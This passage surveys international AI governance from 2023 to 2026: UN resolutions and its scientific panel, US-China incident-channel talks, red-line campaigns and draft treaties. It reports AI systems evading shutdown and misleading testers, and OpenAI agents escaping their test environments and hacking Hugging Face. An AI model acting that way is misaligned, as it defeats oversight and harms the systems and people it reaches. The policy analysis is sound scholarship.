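Kak has the better reading of the text. A government that rejects global governance could sign it without changing anything. Britain had found the Paris statement too weak on security, yet it endorsed this text, which was weaker still. Russell's hope depends on what governments do next. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague could hold their rulers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because its articles were definite, but a promise to deepen one's understanding of security is so vague that it would be hard to show a government had broken it.

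The next summit will take place in Geneva in 2027. The UN plans to hold a meeting of its own dialogue in New York that May and to publish its scientific panel's first full report the same year.

### 118 countries outside

In September 2024 a UN advisory body of outside experts published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report counted which countries had taken part in seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, had joined none.

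The count leaves out UNESCO's Recommendation, which nearly all of those 118 countries had adopted, so they had taken part in some discussions. But they had no say in the texts on the most capable models. The New Delhi summit narrowed this gap considerably, if signing counts as taking part.

Developing countries have mostly put access to computing power, data and training ahead of limits on AI. The Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, argued in 2025 that AI could improve public services, schools and hospitals, but only under rules that gave every country fair access. Its speakers also stressed national sovereignty and the need for developing countries to take a full part in writing the rules.

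The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites estimates in its first report that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. A country that depends on foreign systems it cannot inspect has little control over how they treat its citizens or its language.

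Some governments also suspect that safety rules would protect the advantage of those already ahead in AI. In September 2026, Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Non-nuclear countries had a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty's drafters responded by offering them civilian nuclear technology. In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global AI fund to help poorer countries build their own AI capabilities.

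It is sensible for a country with no frontier developer to restrain to ask for access first. But wider access without better safeguards gives criminals more ways to misuse AI, and the UN panel found that many of the harms fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged. Poorer countries therefore have a strong interest in safety, even if their diplomats spend more time on computing power.

### From consensus to a divided vote

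The UN began with broad agreement on AI and lost it within three years.

| Date | Text or decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2024** | American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote |
| **July 2024** | Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI skills and capacity | Adopted without a vote |
| **September 2024** | Global Digital Compact | Adopted without a vote |
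| **August 2025** | Resolution 79/325, which set up the panel and the dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
| **February 2026** | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| **November 2026** | Russian-led draft on the panel and the dialogue | 79 to 57 in committee, with 47 abstentions |

More than 120 countries backed the first resolution, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Governments agreed to respect human rights in the design and use of AI, and called on each other not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. They also linked the technology to the UN's development goals. General Assembly resolutions like this one are not binding.

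China's resolution four months later dealt with the gap between rich and poor countries. The United States supported it, as China had supported the American resolution, although the two governments were already in a dispute over technology. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reported that the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to attack planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI. The two countries could support each other's resolutions because neither addressed that dispute or military AI.

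The Global Digital Compact, part of a larger agreement on the UN's future, committed members to creating a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on how to govern it. Working out the details took almost another year. Under resolution 79/325, the panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They summarise existing research on non-military AI but do not recommend policies. Governments, companies and others can discuss AI governance in the dialogue, but it cannot make rules.

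Speaking for the EU, Denmark welcomed the consensus as proof that the UN could still respond to a fast-moving technology. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the EU had consistently prioritized a scientifically independent panel and a dialogue open to more than governments, and it secured both. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected serious help with building AI capacity.

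### 117 to 2

Guterres chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The General Assembly normally approves such a list without a vote, but the United States demanded one on 12 February 2026.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had been opaque, AP reported. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank.

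The overreach argument is weak, because a panel that may only summarise research cannot dictate anything. The worry about influence is stronger, since governments can pressure experts even when they formally serve as individuals. Other countries shared this worry and tried to address it from within the process. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the European Union and 15 other countries urged the members to protect the panel's independence, which they considered essential to its legitimacy. Britain asked the panel to publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreement. China wanted it to treat capacity-building as "a core issue".

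### The panel's first report

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel's members wrote that the gap between what AI can do and what people know about managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One study they cite found that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Leading models were also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The panel knew of no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

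It described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol faced the same dilemma and acted before they had proof. Bengio's panel is not allowed to recommend what to do about AI, but Guterres could, and at the launch he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*.

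The report also covers mental health, children, jobs and the loss of languages and cultures, so it is broader than the International AI Safety Report. The two reports' findings on loss of control are not fully independent, because the reports share a chair and draw on much of the same research. The UN report's main addition is its membership, which includes experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Nigeria and Brazil. They put their names to the report but affirmed only broad agreement, and no member had to endorse every point. Five months earlier, governments in New Delhi had been willing to describe loss of control only as potential security aspects. Scientists chosen through the UN were still using language close to Bletchley's after the summits had dropped it.

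The panel can also respond to events. In September, just as world leaders were gathering in New York, it published a brief on an incident from July. AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the brief.

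### The Geneva dialogue

A week after the report came out, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. More than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa, so the countries missing from earlier initiatives helped set the agenda.

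The two chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment.
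- Everyone should consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

The chairs wrote this summary and no government had to approve its wording, so it shows only the rough direction of the discussion and commits nobody. Almost any government could accept all four points. The first presents risk as something to weigh against opportunity, and none of the four mentions dangerous abilities, testing or loss of human control, although the panel had just presented its findings to the same meeting.

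Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcome the wider participation but think the meeting avoided the hard questions. They object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good, which ignores who profits and whether the technology helps development at all. Delegates said little about who was responsible for the harms they discussed, and the meeting largely left out military AI and domestic surveillance. The UN also has no authority to turn the discussion into obligations. Aneja and Gupta want the dialogue to set clear expectations for companies and governments, such as compulsory disclosure.

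The United States, which has three quarters of the largest computers, did not take part in the dialogue. Without it, the dialogue can still help other countries agree on procurement rules, child protection or shared training, but it can do very little about the pace of frontier AI.

### The Security Council

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, endorsed a joint declaration for more oversight of advanced models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026).

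On 23 September France brought frontier AI to the Security Council, whose decisions can bind every member state. The meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI spreads expertise that people can use for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

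The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, disagreed, and either could veto any resolution. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for limits and close cooperation on safety, according to the Russian technology site CNews, and Fu Cong accused some major powers of trying to protect their lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. China's position is closer to what safety campaigners want, but it also suits China as the country in second place, since limits on the most advanced AI would constrain the leader first. Speeches alone don't establish how much either safety or competitive advantage motivates China.

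### Why Europe voted no

Two months later Russia put forward a draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The European Union voted against the draft, although it was titled as a measure to support the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which the EU had backed from the start.

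The committee approved the draft on 24 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on a UN press release from the following day, gives 47 abstentions. Russian reports give 42. Brazil, India and China voted in favour. The full General Assembly takes up the draft in December.

In the 13-point draft, the sponsors affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, asked for wider access for developing countries and warned against a monopoly by a few companies and states. They also included a passage, quoted by the newspaper Kommersant, on protecting human rights throughout the life of AI systems. European governments usually insist on this wording. North Korea's willingness to sponsor it suggests that endorsing the wording alone commits a state to little.

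Ireland, explaining the EU's vote, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had properly discussed it. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly about procedure. Britain complained that the text lacked consensus, and the United States complained that it favoured particular technologies.

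The EU's position looks more consistent in the UN's records than in the two votes. In 2025 the EU had praised a consensus, a panel independent of governments and a dialogue open to outsiders. In 2026 it faced a contested text from one group of governments about how those bodies should work. Mexico voted yes but had a similar concern, and asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. The war in Ukraine probably mattered as well, since few European governments would want to follow Russia's lead at the UN.

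Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, said Western countries were using tricks to delay important decisions. This accusation is unfair to the procedural objections, but it probably appeals to governments that have waited years for help. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in making AI and its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for the poorest countries to take part properly in the next dialogue.

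### China's proposed organisation

China has its own plans for including countries outside the older initiatives. In October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It supports equal rights to develop AI, respect for national sovereignty and a larger role for the UN, and it opposes ideological blocs. In December 2024, China and Zambia started a group at the UN to encourage help with AI skills and infrastructure.

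Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. China suggested basing it in Shanghai, and on the same day published an action plan covering shared infrastructure, open-source models, common standards, help for developing countries, risk assessment and cooperation on safety. The organisation was still only a proposal when President Xi Jinping promoted it in November 2025 at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea.

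The plan appeals to countries that want technology soon and have little hope of getting it from a UN fund. China can offer them capable open models and data centres. An organisation based in Shanghai would also give China influence over standards and make it easier for Chinese companies to sell to its members. As Li presented it, the proposal included no limits on frontier models or inspections of Chinese developers. It would therefore do more for the first of the developing countries' demands than for safety. The United States is very unlikely to join.

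### The call for red lines

Some scientists and politicians thought governments needed a much shorter list, made up only of "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that parties agree should never be allowed. On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the UN, a few months before she joined the scientific panel. More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates, Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and some staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CeSIA, a French safety centre, organised the call with The Future Society and a research centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley.

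The signers asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. They left the choice of lines to governments but gave examples. Some would forbid certain uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or control over the launch of nuclear weapons. Others would forbid developers to build systems that behave in certain ways, such as copying themselves without permission or resisting shutdown.

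China and the United States can both object to software that copies itself onto their computers without agreeing on what a good society looks like. UNESCO's members rejected mass surveillance in 2021, although some of them were known to use AI for it. A ban on unauthorised copying is more promising because it does not threaten any government's way of ruling. However, it needs a test that can show whether a model can copy itself and would do so, and the UN panel found that models are learning to mislead their testers.

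The New Delhi summit was the last AI summit before the deadline, and its declaration contains no red lines. The UN dialogue meets again in May 2027, five months after the deadline.

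## The United States and China, 2023-2026

Alongside the summits and the UN process, the United States and China have held direct talks on AI. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start the talks when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Since then the two countries have promised to exchange views, warn each other about incidents and keep humans in charge of certain decisions, but neither has promised to limit any AI model.

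| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Who reported it | Does it work yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, November 2023** | Government talks on AI risks | Both governments | One round, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | A statement with no means of checking |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | Discussion of guardrails for powerful models | American officials | Talks continued in September |
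| **Washington, September 2026** | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments | First session in September, next one planned for 27 November |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Not operational in mid-November |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Closer coordination on AI safety | China | No mechanism announced |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Humans take part in military decisions | The US Treasury Secretary, in an interview | No written text |

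### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower point in Lima that November. Both governments reported that the two leaders wanted humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already taken this position in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Each side probably gave up little, because few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. The commitment also covers only the final decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a reported attack could, without breaking the agreement, rely on an AI system to judge whether the missiles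 were real.

### From Beijing to Washington

The Trump administration took up the subject in 2026, after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos had made both governments worry about AI that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to fear that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and infrastructure stayed exposed. China therefore had its own reasons to want rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

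Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were discussing guardrails. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent doubted that China would be holding these talks if it were ahead of the United States, and he wanted to roll out "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" to the world. China was unlikely to accept guardrails on those terms, but the talks continued.

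On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that China did not answer immediately. China accepted within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

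The two governments announced the result separately, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. In nearly identical words, both governments said they would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while China promised it "in November".

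The two governments differ on what to call the technology. The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces, says the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials were still writing "AI" the next day. The name hardly matters for safety, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about any agreement that only one government has announced.

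### What the dialogue is for

The dialogue commits the two governments to talk. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads the trade negotiations, chaired the first session in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The newspaper reported that officials were preparing the next session for 27 November through the same channels they use for trade.

The advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But they do not test models or command armies, and a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt their work on AI. China has let a dispute stop unrelated safety talks before. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

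Bessent said in a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This would be useful even between rivals, because if American and Chinese testers use different methods, neither government can tell from the other's results how dangerous a model is. The exchange would not stop either government from releasing a model that had failed its tests.

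### What a working incident channel needs

The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting cited by the American broadcaster VOA (2026). Senior officials were contacting one another directly instead. The delay is not yet a sign of bad faith, since the Board of Trade also took months to start. Trump and Xi agreed on it in May, it began work in late September, and its agricultural group first met on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). But farm trade is a better-defined subject. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the AI negotiators have yet to explain publicly which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

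The United States and China first need to define an incident. The American proposal covered threats to national security, but an engineer who discovers that a model has escaped may not know whose security it threatens. A list of events would be easier to apply. It could include a model copying itself outside its developer's control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and an attack by AI agents on a hospital or power grid.

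The two countries also need a threshold for what to report. If each side reported every attempted hack, the other would soon stop reading the reports, and if they reserved the channel for catastrophes, nobody would have practised using it. One possible threshold is a real chance of harm in the other country, which resembles the test in the nuclear notification convention that followed Chernobyl. Each side should also report anything the other could mistake for a deliberate act, even if it does no damage. For example, if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese electricity company by mistake, Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for the start of an attack.

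Most definitions of an incident would cover the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, but it is less clear that the hack would meet the threshold. Although Hugging Face is an American company, it hosts Chinese developers' models, so China had some reason to want a warning.

A reporting deadline matters more for software than for nuclear fallout, because an AI agent can reach another continent in less than a second. The negotiators could require a short first warning within hours and a fuller account later. The deadline would have to run from when the developer discovers the problem, but neither government can be sure of hearing about it then. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The companies' voluntary accord with the White House sets no reporting deadlines.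 China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Some lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

When the hotline between Washington and Moscow was set up in 1963, each leader knew about his own missiles and needed only a quick way to talk about them. The main difference today is that an American president could have a perfect line to Beijing and still not know there was anything to discuss, because the AI company concerned had not told him.

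Each side also needs named offices that are staffed at all hours and have authority to act. Contact between Bessent and He works only while both are in office, available and willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. No agreement can force an official to answer, but regular test messages make it harder to let a line fall out of use.

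Finally, the governments need to protect secrets. A full report of an escape might reveal what the model can do and which software weakness it used, and the other side could exploit that weakness before anyone repaired it. The sender could instead share only what the receiver needs to defend itself, such as the kind of system under attack, the signs to look for and whether the developer has regained control, and withhold the model's weights and design. Each government would also have to promise not to use a warning as grounds for sanctions, because otherwise the other would have a good reason not to send one.

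### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not mention military AI.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

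The first of these rules would require a person to take part when software chooses which drone to send or which radar signal to ignore, while the last would let an officer order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. Neither government has explained what makes an action "major" or how much a person must do, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi may have accepted a definite rule in private, or he may have repeated his usual phrase about human control, which Bessent then exaggerated.

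The American and Chinese armed forces both have reasons to prefer the loosest version of human involvement, in which an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute counts as "involved" despite deciding little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone first defines which decisions they must make themselves. Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

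Even a clear rule would be very hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that requires an officer's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight.

### What "under human control" means

Xi told Trump in Washington that AI "must be kept under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and he said much the same in Shenzhen. Bessent speaks of keeping human judgment in command. Both governments evidently favor such language, but it does not specify which humans, which systems or what kind of control.

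The principle of human control fits very different situations. An AI system that plans a surprise attack exactly as a general ordered is under human control, and so is one that helps the police track dissidents. A Chinese official might consider a model out of control if it discussed forbidden political subjects, since Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". An American official would probably call the same discussion free speech. Both dislike systems that nobody controls. A model that copies itself onto new computers, or resists its developer's attempts to shut it down, breaks the principle under any interpretation.

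For now the phrase commits both governments to reject that outcome, but not to take any precaution against it. A real commitment would require developers to show that they can stop a model, test whether it evades oversight, and hold it back if it does. It might eventually bar them from building some models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right, the two presidents have endorsed a principle that forbids what several American companies are trying to build, though neither has said so publicly.

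### Chips and supply chains

While their officials discussed safety, the two countries kept competing for the hardware that AI needs. The United States limits which chips China can buy. The best chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, from the second tier of the American chipmaker Nvidia's range. Bessent says they have ordered few. In May, Lee said that Chinese officials had slowed earlier purchases because they feared depending on American technology, although Chinese AI companies badly want the computing power.

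Some of those companies had instead rented advanced chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting such rentals, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster dates the start of the rule to 19 November, the day of the meeting.

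On 15 November the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. The signatories promised to work together against economic coercion and the theft and smuggling of AI technology. When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it did not mean to isolate any country. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by criticising closed and exclusive groupings.

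American officials see no contradiction between these measures and the talks. Bessent thinks that Chinese models are dangerous, that AI-based attacks come from them, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. This view has some merit, since a model that finds software weaknesses can help defenders repair them. But a government that relies on its lead for safety will see almost any limit on its own laboratories as a danger.

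Keeping chips out of the September talks made it easier to agree on the channel, much as the biologists at Asilomar agreed more easily once they had left weapons off the agenda. It also prevented the United States from offering China access to chips, which is probably what China wants most. If Washington ever asks for a major concession, such as inspections of Chinese data centres, that access is an obvious thing to offer in return.

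The leaders also disagree about who should make rules. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had already asked for shared rules and technical standards in July. Trump is less hostile to a bilateral deal. After Shenzhen, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

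### The scientists' version

Chinese and Western scientists have gone much further in unofficial meetings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu.

Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, describes their first three meetings. In Beijing in 2024 they agreed on red lines. Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice later that year they worked out how governments might enforce these lines:

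- Developers would register advanced models and test them for early signs of a forbidden ability.
- A model that showed such signs would need a safety case, meaning a detailed argument, with evidence, that the chance of harm was low.
- An international body would bring national safety authorities together, and experts would set up incident reporting and emergency plans.
- Independent funds would pay for research on safety and on ways to check other countries' claims without exposing their secrets. The funds would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development.

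Gardels compares these dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957, and credits Pugwash with helping to bring about the test ban and other treaties. He co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, Pugwash did let Soviet and American scientists discuss verification before their governments were ready to, and the new dialogues could do the same. The dialogues show that people from both countries can agree on definite rules, but they are weaker evidence of what the governments will accept, because the scientists came as individuals who already worried about AI and were not responsible for protecting a chip industry or an army. The two governments agreed on an incident channel two years after the Venice meeting, but Mythos is a more likely cause than the dialogues.

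### Will the talks grow?

Hopeful observers expect small agreements to lead to larger ones, as the Cold War hotline came before decades of arms control. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing thinks the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management may help stability outlast the two leaders' friendship. China reported that the two sides also agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The talks have progressed since 2024, from one bad-tempered meeting in Geneva to a standing dialogue and a planned channel, though the Geneva meeting was also meant to be a first step.

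Sceptics suspect that the talks are cover for a race. They can quote Trump, who said before the Washington summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After Shenzhen he said that "whoever wins SI wins". Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious, claiming in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. Lee adds that China's government sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead even while it discusses limits on them.

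The overwhelming evidence of a race doesn't show that the talks are a sham, because a government that wants to win also wants to avoid a war that starts with a misunderstood cyberattack. Vague talks can serve as cover because they reassure voters and require nothing of either government, but a channel with a definition, a deadline and staff would be poor cover because each side would have to disclose embarrassing failures to its main rival. How much the two governments do to set up such a channel in the next few months will be better evidence of their intentions than either president's statements.

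Others think mistrust rules out anything more ambitious. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative US Heritage Foundation, concluded after the Beijing summit that strategic competition had not changed. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said much the same about Shenzhen in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and warned against "excessive illusions". This is the most convincing view at present on limits for frontier models. China would have to believe that the limits were not meant to preserve the American lead, and the United States would have to believe that China was not secretly training a stronger model. The events of November gave neither government much reason for such trust.

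Mistrust is less of an obstacle to warnings, which are most useful between countries that expect the worst of each other. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will probably spend most of their time on tariffs. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, and the Democrats who take control of Congress that month want tighter controls on chips.

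## Proposals for a binding AI treaty, 2023-2026

Researchers have written much of what a binding treaty on frontier AI might contain, but no government has adopted any of their drafts. The mildest proposals would have an international body check countries' laws, while the strictest would ban the training of more powerful models and have inspectors watch nearly all the world's AI chips.

### Certifying countries or inspecting companies

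*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) takes civil aviation as its main model. The international aviation and shipping bodies set standards. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, they then check whether each country has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them. The proposed new International AI Organization would certify countries in a similar way. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, explains that certified countries would refuse to import goods containing AI from uncertified ones and might also refuse to sell them AI chips.

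A few countries could start such a scheme, and companies would deal only with their own regulators. But a body that certifies laws may know little about any particular model, and the proposal leaves out military and intelligence systems. The import ban would also be harder to enforce than the ozone treaty's, because a customs officer may not be able to tell which AI model a machine runs or who trained it.

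*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would inspect companies and data centres directly. Like the IAEA, it would write safety standards, check compliance and spread the benefits of the technology. It would not stop frontier development. Belfield expected the agency to develop in five steps: governments test models, their safety institutes cooperate, governments agree on safeguards at the summits, the agency monitors compliance, and auditors visit data centres. The first two steps have happened, but the third stalled when governments failed to agree on risk thresholds before the Paris summit.

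A companion agreement would deny advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified. The threat would work on most countries because they import their advanced chips. It would work less well on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, or on China, which is building its own supply.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviews the aviation and shipping bodies, among others, and concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy an existing institution. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, start instead from what it would take to stop everyone from building superintelligence. They believe companies are on course to build it before anyone knows how to control it.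 Their draft treaty borrows clauses from nuclear, chemical and naval agreements.

| Proposal | What inspectors check | Effect on frontier development | Pressure to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation model** (Trager and colleagues) | Countries' rules and enforcement | Continues under common standards | Trade bans |
| **IAEA model** (Belfield) | Companies, models and eventually data centres | Continues under common safeguards | Access to advanced chips |
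| **Halt** (Scher and colleagues) | Chips, training and research | Stops, possibly for decades | Access to chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

### A limit on training

Scher and colleagues propose limiting the computation used to train a model, because inspectors can estimate it in advance, while the model's abilities are hard to predict before training. They measure computation in floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

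| Training | Total operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| **Medium** | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| **Large** | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| **Further training of models that predate the treaty** | Above 10²³ | Banned |

Belfield puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would cover any new model trained with more than a twentieth of that. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed the limit. The treaty would let people keep using them, and its technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

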